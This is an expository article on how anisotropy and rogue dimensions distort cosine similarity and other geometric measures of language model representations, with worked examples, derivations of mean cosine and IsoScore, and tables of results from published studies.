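# Anisotropy and rogue dimensions as confounds in measures of representation geometry

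## What geometric measures read from a language model

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers treat each vector as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and measure how the points are arranged. If "cup" and "mug" are close together, or if the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", researchers take that as evidence of what the model has learned about words. Two common properties of the vectors interfere with these measurements. One is anisotropy, any departure from a cloud centered on the origin with equal variance in all directions. Often it takes the form of a large component that all the vectors share. The other is the rogue dimension, a single coordinate whose mean or variance is so large that it dominates the result.

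### From a token to a vector

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, follow a token through the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. The model looks the token up in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and combines that row with information about the token's position. The resulting vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Inside each block an attention layer brings in a weighted sum of information from other tokens, a feedforward network transforms the result, and each of the two adds its output to the vector already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

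$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the model's vector for one token at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts these dot products into probabilities for the next token.

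A 12-layer model produces 130 vectors for a ten-token sentence, one per token from each layer plus the ten that enter the first block. Researchers have to pick a layer when they measure a word's vector, and they usually average over the tokens to get a single vector for the sentence.

Older methods such as word2vec left no such choice. Word2vec learns one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, called a static embedding, by training a classifier to tell a word's real neighbors in text from randomly drawn words. Its vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about loans and in a sentence about a river. A hidden state is contextual: if "pond" and "trees" come earlier in the sentence, attention can carry information from them into the vector for "bank". A left-to-right model uses only the context up to the current word. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", it computes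 the hidden state for "it" before reaching "tired", so that vector would be identical if the sentence ended in "too wide". BERT, an older model that processes the words on both sides, can give "it" a different vector in each sentence. The chapter *Masked Language Models* in the same textbook reproduces a plot of BERT vectors for "die" from many sentences, in which the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters. The geometry therefore carries information about meaning, but that information is difficult to measure with a single number.

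### The measures

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so a and b both have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths, which gives 24/25 = 0.96. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for opposite vectors. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the vectors. Here a − b = (−1, 1), so the distance is about 1.41.

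Cosine and distance can disagree about which items are close. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, represent three words by how often each occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

The cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and between "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018, which seems sensible. By Euclidean distance, however, "digital" is closer to "cherry" (about 2,404) than to "information" (about 2,833), because "information" has larger counts and therefore a longer vector. Cosine removes the effect of length, which is a large part of its appeal, but it does not remove the effect of a direction that all the vectors share.

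The mean, the covariance and the principal components describe a whole sample. For example, the four vectors (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5) have mean (10, 4). Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both coordinates. Their covariance is the average product of the two deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, and its positive sign means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the sample varies along them. Here the first runs along the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 9, and the second along (1, −1), with variance 1. The first direction therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, even though the two coordinates have equal variance. Inspecting coordinates one at a time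 would reveal a rogue dimension but not a dominant direction like this one.

### Three claims that rest on these numbers

The simplest claim is that two items are similar. A search engine relies on this claim when it returns a page about automobile maintenance for the query "car repair". Researchers test the claim by comparing cosines with human ratings, such as those in the SimLex-999 dataset, where "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8 out of 10 and "hole" and "agreement" score 0.3.

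A stronger claim is that offsets, the differences between vectors, can encode relations. Analogy questions such as "France is to Paris as China is to what?" rely on this claim. If Paris minus France points in the same direction as Beijing minus China, and the same holds for other countries and their capitals, then the shared direction may encode the relation "capital of". Researchers usually compare offsets by measuring the cosine between them.

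The remaining claim is about how two whole spaces compare. Two spaces can differ in scale and orientation, so that no coordinates match, and still agree on which items are close together. For example, an English model might place "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "truck", and a French model might do the same with "chien", "chat" and "camion". Researchers measure this agreement with methods such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise dissimilarities.

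### How a property of the cloud moves the score

A confound, in this setting, is a property of the whole cloud of vectors that moves the score whether or not the claimed structure exists. The plainest case is a shared component. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) stand at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. Add (0, 0, 50) to both. The dot product becomes 12 − 12 + 2500 = 2500, each length becomes √2525, and the cosine jumps to 0.990. Nothing about the relation between the two vectors has changed, and even the distance between them is still 7.07. The same addition does this to other pairs:

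| Pair before the addition | Cosine before | Cosine after adding (0, 0, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.9996 |
| (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) | 0 | 0.9901 |
| (3, 4, 0) and (−3, −4, 0) | −1 | 0.9802 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, −0.3, 0) | 0 | 0.9999 |

For the three pairs of length 5, the entire scale from −1 to 1 now fits between 0.98 and 1. These pairs keep their order, but rankings can change when vectors differ in length. The two vectors in the last row are as unrelated as those in the second row, but because they are shorter, they now rank above the pair that really was similar.

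Values like these are common in practice. According to *Lost in State Space* (2026), sentence vectors averaged from BERT have a typical pairwise cosine of about 0.99, and the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer model, reach 0.9999. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 8 degrees and less than 1 degree. In such a space, a cosine of 0.97 between "doctor" and "nurse" would not be evidence that the words are related, since two random words might score higher. For this reason, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs at each layer and treats raw cosine as unreliable for its comparisons of computer code. Cosine can also mislead for reasons other than a shared component. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved for a class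 of linear models that the cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary or depend on how the model was regularized.

A component m shared by every vector cancels out of offsets, since (queen + m) − (king + m) = queen − king. But the similarity between offsets can reflect the gap between two classes of words. Suppose the countries lie far from the capitals, with France at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (10, −1) and Beijing at (10, 1). The correct offsets, (10, −2) and (10, 2), have a cosine of 0.92, but the wrong pairings, France with Beijing and China with Paris, both give (10, 0) and so have a cosine of exactly 1. The high cosine between the correct offsets comes from the gap between the classes, so it is not good evidence for a "capital of" direction that matches each country with its capital. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, identified this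 effect in static embeddings and compared true pairs with shuffled ones to separate it from the relation itself. They concluded that the gap between classes may explain part of the embeddings' apparent success. Several popular embeddings still passed the stricter comparison, so a confounded test does not show that the structure is absent.

Unequal variance can distort comparisons of whole spaces. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It generalized perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. By RSA, this network was very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained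 only on the hard feature were not especially similar to each other either. Anyone relying on these scores would wrongly conclude that the two-feature network had little to do with the hard task.

### Bad for the model, or bad for the measurement

Anisotropy can make cosine similarity unreliable without being a defect of the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the field first treated anisotropy as a pathology. Several of the reasons it lists are problems for people who use the vectors afterwards, because anisotropy degrades similarity-based reasoning and complicates probing, the practice of training a simple classifier on hidden states to find out what they encode. A standard transformer doesn't compute the cosine between two hidden states to predict a word, so an unreliable cosine does not by itself imply worse predictions.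 The paper also cites work in which explicitly controlling the geometry during training favored keeping anisotropy or even increasing it.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, give the most direct evidence that a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity is a poor guide to its effect on a model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in four older models and recorded how far the models' word predictions shifted. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue coordinates often mattered more than an average coordinate, so removing them is not always harmless.

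A shared component can also harm low-precision training through rounding error, which correcting cosine similarities does not remove. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, studied training with 4-bit numbers, a format in which the values in a block share one scale. A few very large values stretch that scale, so the ordinary values are rounded to a few levels. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the mean vector grew during training until, in deep layers, it typically accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the most extreme values. Storing the mean separately reduced the gap in training loss relative to 16-bit training to 1.19%, compared with 2.05% for an existing method from NVIDIA.

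The remedies therefore differ. Cao and colleagues had to change how the model trains, while subtracting the mean from a saved copy of the hidden states changes the cosines but not the model's predictions. Retrieval systems fall between the two cases. When a search tool ranks documents by the cosine of their vectors, a misleading score sends the user to the wrong page even if the underlying model predicts text well.

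## Anisotropy and the measures of it

A cloud of representation vectors can be anisotropic in two ways. Its mean may lie far from the origin, or its variance may be much greater in some directions than in others. A cloud with neither property is isotropic. Either can occur alone, as in a spherical cloud far from the origin or a long, thin cloud centered on it.

Let μ be the mean of the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. The eigenvalues of Σ, λ₁ to λ_d, are the variances along the d principal components. Together they form the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance T. A cloud has a common mean if μ is not zero, and unequal variance if the eigenvalues are not all equal.

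Researchers have used "anisotropy" for both a mean far from the origin and unequal variance across directions, which has caused confusion. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) called vectors isotropic if their directions are uniformly distributed, and tested this with the average cosine of random pairs. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) defined isotropy as a property of the covariance matrix alone, so the mean doesn't affect it. By their definition, a spherical cloud of vectors far from the origin is perfectly isotropic, even though any two of its vectors have a cosine near 1.

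### Random words with high cosines

Ethayarajh's study made anisotropy a standard concern in work on language models. It covered BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that reads text in both directions with a recurrent network. Ethayarajh ran the models on sentences from similarity benchmarks and kept only words that appear in at least five different contexts. At every layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word vectors at random and averaged the cosines between them. The average would be 0 if the vectors' directions were uniformly distributed. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, layer 12. The average generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores context, had an average of about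 0.

Ethayarajh mainly wanted to know how much a word's vector depends on its context, and measured this by self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. A high score means little if random pairs of words also score high, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average at each layer. After this correction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, so the variety of a word's contexts seemed to matter more than its number of meanings. The vectors of words in the same sentence grew more similar with depth in ELMo and less similar in BERT. In GPT-2 they were no more similar than the vectors of random words.

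Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs shifts the scale but does not undo its compression. Suppose random pairs average 0.6 in one layer and a word's self-similarity is 0.9, so its corrected score is 0.3 out of a possible 0.4. In another layer, random pairs average 0.98 and the word's self-similarity is 0.995, so its corrected score is 0.015 out of a possible 0.02. Both corrected scores are three quarters of their maximum, yet the first is twenty times the second. This weakens the conclusion that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific, because random pairs there average nearly 1 and the corrected score had to be close to 0 however the model used context.

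This problem affects another of Ethayarajh's results less, at least for ELMo and BERT. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variance among a word's vectors, and in those two models this was true before any correction. In GPT-2 the uncorrected share was around 30% in layers 2 to 11, so the low figure for that model depends on the correction.

### What the average cosine measures

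A short derivation shows which departure from isotropy the average cosine detects. Draw two vectors independently and write them as x = μ + a and y = μ + b, where a and b are deviations from the mean. Their dot product is

$$x \cdot y = \mu \cdot \mu + \mu \cdot b + a \cdot \mu + a \cdot b$$

The deviations average to zero and are independent, so the last three terms vanish on average and the mean dot product is ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. By the same reasoning, the average squared length of a single vector is ‖μ‖² + T. If the vectors do not differ much in length, the product of two lengths is close to this value, and

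$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + T}$$

The average cosine is therefore roughly the share of the vectors' squared length that comes from the common mean. This is exact if all vectors have the same length. It becomes less accurate as the lengths vary more, because cosine weights short and long vectors equally. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the average cosine is exactly the squared length of the mean of the scaled vectors.

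In this formula, mean cosine depends on the total variance but not on how that variance is divided among the directions, so it measures the common mean rather than unequal variance.

Three artificial clouds of vectors illustrate the consequences. Each has 768 dimensions, like the hidden states of the smaller BERT and GPT-2 models, and its coordinates vary independently. In the "spread mean" cloud, every coordinate has mean 3 and variance 1. The squared length of the mean is 768 × 9 = 6,912 and the total variance is 768, so the mean cosine is 6,912/7,680 = 0.90. The "concentrated mean" cloud has the same variances and a mean of the same length, but only one coordinate has a nonzero mean, which is 83.1. In the "stretched" cloud, one coordinate is +300 for half the vectors and −300 for the other half, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 90,000. The other 767 coordinates have mean 0 and variance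 1.

| Cloud | Mean cosine | Typical single cosine | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 768 | 692 | 1 |
| Concentrated mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 768 | 692 | 1 |
| Stretched | 0 | +0.99 or −0.99 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.00002 |

Mean cosine cannot distinguish the cloud with a spread mean from the one with a concentrated mean. A single coordinate produces almost the entire score in the concentrated cloud, while all 768 contribute equally in the spread one, so telling them apart requires a breakdown by coordinate. Mean cosine is more misleading for the stretched cloud. It is 0, the value for perfect isotropy, even though every pair of vectors points in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction, because the positive and negative cosines cancel in the average. Also reporting the standard deviation of the cosines, about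 0.99 here, would reveal this.

The last three columns of the table contain measures of the spectrum. They clearly identify the stretched cloud but don't show that the other two have a common mean.

### Counting the directions that carry the variance

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

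The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions, d, if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. A two-dimensional cloud with variances 9 and 1 along its principal components has a participation ratio of 100/82 = 1.22, closer to a line than to a disk.

A simpler measure is the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 70% or 90%. It can disagree strongly with the participation ratio. If one direction in a 768-dimensional cloud has half the variance and the other 767 split the rest evenly, the participation ratio is only about 4, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest one so much weight. Reaching 90% of the variance, however, takes 615 components. A low participation ratio is therefore good evidence of a dominant direction, but it does not show that the other directions together hold little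 variance.

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to turn the spectrum into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation has these steps:

1. Rotate the cloud so that its principal components become the coordinate axes, and list the variances λ along them.
2. Rescale the list to length √d. Call the result λ̂.
3. Measure the distance from λ̂ to the list (1, 1, …, 1), which stands for equal variance, and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(d − √d)). The result, δ, runs from 0 for equal variance to 1 for a line.
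4. Convert δ into a number of dimensions, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))²/d.
5. Rescale k to run from 0 to 1, which gives IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

Most of this machinery cancels. Since λ̂ and the list of ones both have squared length d, the squared distance between them is 2d − 2Σλ̂. Then δ²(d − √d) = d − Σλ̂, and the number of dimensions becomes k = (Σλ̂)²/d. Substituting λ̂ = √d · λ/‖λ‖ leaves (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is the participation ratio. So

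$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}$$

The two-dimensional cloud with variances 9 and 1 should score 0.22 by this formula. Rudman and colleagues sampled points from a cloud with the same ratio of variances and obtained 0.216. The score did not change when they rotated the points.

IsoScore*, a later variant by Rudman and Eickhoff, applies the same steps to a covariance matrix stabilized by shrinkage, which reduces noise in the estimate. It is differentiable almost everywhere, which makes it convenient for training. Bernas and colleagues derived the closed form above for IsoScore* and pointed out its main limitation. The score depends on the spectrum only through the participation ratio, so it measures how much the variances differ but not which directions have the large ones. The stretched cloud would keep its score if its long axis ran diagonally across all 768 coordinates. Every coordinate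 would then have a variance of about 118, so the cloud would have a dominant direction but no rogue dimension.

The same property makes IsoScore* a poor guide to whether a correction has removed the right directions. Bernas and colleagues give the example of a cloud with variances 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, which scores 0.073. Deleting the two dominant directions removes 99.1% of the variance, but the score falls to 0.002 because the two remaining variances differ by a factor of a thousand.

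Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on Wikipedia text, and every value was below 0.18. In 768 dimensions, that corresponds to a participation ratio below about 139. The score did not drop significantly from early to late layers, whereas mean cosine had suggested that deeper layers are more anisotropic. In these models, then, the trend with depth seems to come from the common mean rather than the variance. The mean was large in GPT-2, with coordinates ranging from −32 to 198.

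That pattern may not extend to other models. Bernas and colleagues decomposed feedforward activations from the small open models Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M into 600 learned directions. At the end of training, a single component accounted for 70% of the variance in the last layer of both models, while in a middle layer it took more than 100 components to account for the same share.

Rudman and colleagues also found lower mean cosines than earlier studies had. They used 250,000 random pairs and suspected that the earlier samples, some as small as 1,000 pairs, were too noisy. But sampling noise can explain only small differences. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of a mean over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Larger differences probably come from the choice of text and tokens.

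### Values in newer models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embeddings, the rows of the embedding matrix, in six open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

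Shravan sets SmolLM2 aside as the smallest model and describes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next one, Llama-3.2-1B. That figure compares the lengths of the mean vectors, which depend on each model's scale. Multiplying every vector by ten would make the mean ten times longer but leave all the cosines unchanged. By mean cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama. The two columns rank the models differently because GPT-OSS-120B's vectors are much longer. By the approximation derived above, its mean length of 21.99 and mean cosine of 0.05 imply a typical vector length of roughly 100, compared with about 1 for Llama.

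Older models also show no connection between vector length and cosine. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compares all pairs of input embeddings in 13 of them. T5-small has vectors of average length 522 and a mean cosine of 0.06, while uncased BERT-base has vectors of average length 1.4 and a mean cosine of 0.44. Mean cosine also varies widely between closely related models. It is 0.14 in cased BERT-base, compared with 0.44 in the uncased version, and 0.02 in RoBERTa-base, compared with 0.32 in RoBERTa-large.

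Low values for input embeddings do not imply low values for the hidden states of later layers. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured the mean cosine between random words across the layers of several versions of Llama. It rose sharply at the second layer, dropped, stayed stable through the middle layers and, in most versions, rose again toward the end. They also tested whether representations with high mean cosine are worse. Some versions had received contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts farther apart. The version trained this way on labeled pairs had the highest mean cosine of all, but classifiers trained on its vectors to predict properties of words generally did best.

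Mamba-130M's raw internal states still have the most extreme value, 0.9999. By the approximation, the common mean accounts for 99.99% of their squared length, leaving 0.01% for the differences between sentences. *Lost in State Space* reports that the cosines of 1,000 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.000044. A classifier trained on the final states to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences.

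Even so, a higher mean cosine did not always go with a worse ranking of sentence pairs. On a benchmark of human similarity ratings, one way of extracting sentence vectors from Mamba gave a mean cosine of 0.9999 and a rank correlation of 0.32 with the ratings. Averaging the model's outputs gave a lower mean cosine of 0.9966 but also a lower correlation of 0.24. These numbers need some caution because they come from one small model, and because 0.9966 is hard to reconcile with the mean cosine of 0.453 that the same paper reports for averaged outputs on ten unrelated sentences.

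### Is the cloud a narrow cone?

Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone, and many later papers repeat the phrase. The width of such a cone depends on the mean cosine, because a vector's cosine with the common direction is, on average, the square root of the mean cosine. A mean cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees, and the 0.6 of GPT-2's middle layers corresponds to 39 degrees. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* reports a mean cosine slightly above 0.2 for BERT on a corpus of physics texts, which gives about 63 degrees. For the input embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, the angle is 77 degrees. At angles near the top of this range, "cone" is misleading because the vectors cover most of a half-space.

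The image of a narrow cone can mislead even when the angle is small. In the spread-mean cloud, nearly every vector lies about 18 degrees from the common direction, and almost none lies close to it. After the common mean is subtracted, the vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. The stretched cloud looks more like two beams pointing in opposite directions. Rudman and colleagues likewise concluded that highly anisotropic vectors need not form a narrow cone, because the covariance matrix does not determine the shape of a cloud.

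Clusters, like a cone, can produce a high average cosine. Suppose half the vectors point almost exactly along one axis and half along another at a right angle to it. Pairs from the same cluster have a cosine near 1 and pairs from different clusters a cosine near 0, so the average is about 0.5. A cone with that average would have its axis midway between the clusters, where there are no vectors. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters in the vectors of models such as BERT, along with low-dimensional manifolds (curved sheets or lines within the larger space). They argued that these spaces are isotropic in some sense despite the high cosines between vectors. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) summarizes their result as local isotropy and takes it as a sign that the models already use the space well.

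Studies disagree on how far this holds. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) sorted vectors into clusters, centered each cluster on its own mean and measured isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the choice of measure may explain the conflict, because the earlier work relied on cosine similarity. Mean cosine cannot resolve the conflict, since centering a cluster brings its mean cosine close to zero whatever its spectrum. A direct test would compare the variances along the principal components of each cluster.

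## Rogue dimensions and how they take over cosine similarity

A high mean cosine can come from all the coordinates together or from one coordinate alone. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each coordinate contributes in four 12-layer models: BERT, its retrained variant RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to three of the 768 coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, contributed most of the mean cosine.

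### One term per coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum, so it splits exactly into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For the vectors (3, 4, 50) and (4, −3, 50), the three coordinates contribute 0.005, −0.005 and 0.990 to the cosine, so the third accounts for all of it. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, then divided by the mean cosine to get that coordinate's share. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%. The table shows the two layers of each model with the highest mean cosine, plus two sets of static embeddings.

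| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
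| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

A coordinate's large share of the mean cosine matters less when that mean is low. In BERT's layer 2, one coordinate accounts for 79% of the mean cosine, but the mean is only 0.22, so that coordinate adds about 0.18 to a typical cosine.

When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five coordinates with the largest shares, the mean cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurement of self-similarity. With all coordinates included, a word's vectors in different contexts were no more alike than the vectors of random words in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. After the five coordinates were deleted, a word's vectors were clearly more alike than those of random words in every layer. A few coordinates therefore caused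 most of the apparent loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer by distorting the measure.

### A large mean and a large variance do different harm

A coordinate's share of the mean cosine depends on its mean, $\mu_i$. For two independent vectors $u$ and $v$, the average of $u_i v_i$ is $\mu_i^2$, so if the vectors have similar lengths, the share is about $\mu_i^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The variance of $u_i v_i$ is $2\mu_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_i^4$, where $\sigma_i$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. A coordinate that never varies can therefore account for nearly all of the mean cosine without adding to the differences between pairs.

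Suppose one coordinate has the same large value c in every vector, and let u′ and v′ be the rest of the two vectors. If c is much larger than their lengths, then

$$\cos(u,v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u' - v'\rVert^2}{2c^2}$$

Every cosine is now close to 1, but the similarity ranking of the pairs still depends on the other coordinates. The ranking follows the distance between u′ and v′ rather than the angle between them, so short vectors look more similar than long ones.

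A coordinate with a large variance does more damage because it controls how pairs rank by cosine similarity. In the stretched cloud described earlier, a single coordinate determined whether each cosine was near 1 or near −1. A table of each coordinate's share of the average cosine would not reveal it, because its mean was zero.

A constant coordinate has no effect on Euclidean distance, but one with a large variance can dominate distance as easily as cosine.

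### What remains after one coordinate is gone

To test whether rogue dimensions also control the differences between pairs, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates with the largest shares and recomputed all the cosines. They calculated r², the squared correlation between the old cosines and the new ones. An r² of 1 means the remaining coordinates account for all the variation in the original cosines, and 0 means they account for none of it.

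| Model and layer | Combined share of top three | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 70% | 0.991 | 0.849 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 3 | 80% | 0.514 | 0.504 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

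After one coordinate is deleted from BERT's layer 11, cosines computed from the remaining 767 explain only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines. The figure is 2.8% for XLNet's last layer and 99.8% for word2vec.

The GPT-2 rows show the difference between mean and variance in a real model. Three coordinates contribute 70% of the mean cosine in layer 3, yet deleting them leaves r² at 0.849, so they mostly shift the scores upward. In layer 11 they contribute only slightly more, but deleting them lowers r² to 0.352. Deleting just one coordinate there has little effect, probably because the other two are equally large and vary with the same tokens.

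The test has two weaknesses. It selects coordinates by their contribution to the mean cosine, so it can miss one with a high variance and a mean near zero. Ordinary correlation is also sensitive to extreme cases. If a small group of unusual tokens produces most of the spread, r² can be close to zero even though most other pairs keep their order. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that deleting a few coordinates drastically changes which pairs are similar. A rank correlation that left out the unusual tokens would have tested that conclusion better.

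They repeated the experiment with Euclidean distance, deleting the coordinates with the highest variance. In GPT-2's layer 9, r² was 0.002 after they deleted three coordinates. In layer 3 it was 0.257, compared with 0.849 for cosine, so distance can be unreliable in a layer where cosine is mostly sound. The published distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures in every layer, which looks like a copying error, so GPT-2 and BERT provide more reliable evidence. The published results for deleting five coordinates also match those for deleting three in every layer of all four transformers.

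### The XLNet coordinate in numbers

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates have an average of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If a token's value on coordinate 667 is 180, that coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to the vector's squared length, and the other 767 together add about 460.

For two such tokens, the cosine is 1 if the remaining 767 coordinates are identical, 32,400/32,860 = 0.986 if they form a right angle, and 0.972 if they point in opposite directions. Those 767 coordinates can therefore change the cosine by at most 0.028.

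If the coordinate is instead 20 in one of the two tokens, and the remaining parts are still at a right angle, the cosine drops from 0.986 to 0.68. That drop is eleven times the full range of change that all the other coordinates can produce together.

The coordinate must vary across real tokens, because a constant value of 180 would give a mean cosine of 0.986, but Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.884. For instance, a value near zero at about 7% of tokens would produce the lower mean. This fits the removal test, in which the other coordinates explained almost nothing.

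### Position zero, full stops and the model's predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer to see which tokens produce the extremes. The values often formed two groups, one of which belonged to a particular token or position. In all four models, the rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to the full stop, position 0 (the start of the input), or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens at position 0 had a mean cosine above 0.99. Elsewhere the mean was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

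This can mislead anyone who feeds GPT-2 one word at a time, because each single-token word then sits at position 0 and unrelated words get almost identical representations. Comparing a word on its own with the same word inside a sentence mostly measures the difference in position.

Setting the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel tested each of the last four layers separately and measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. In XLNet's last layer, zeroing even the coordinate that supplies 97% of the mean cosine had a negligible effect.

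That seems to conflict with *BERT Busters*, in which Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that a few coordinates are vital. Layer normalization rescales each vector, then applies a learned scale and a learned bias to every coordinate. When they set both parameters to zero for one coordinate of RoBERTa, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to an ordinary coordinate gave a loss of 2.03 on average. They also observed damage in XLNet and GPT-2.

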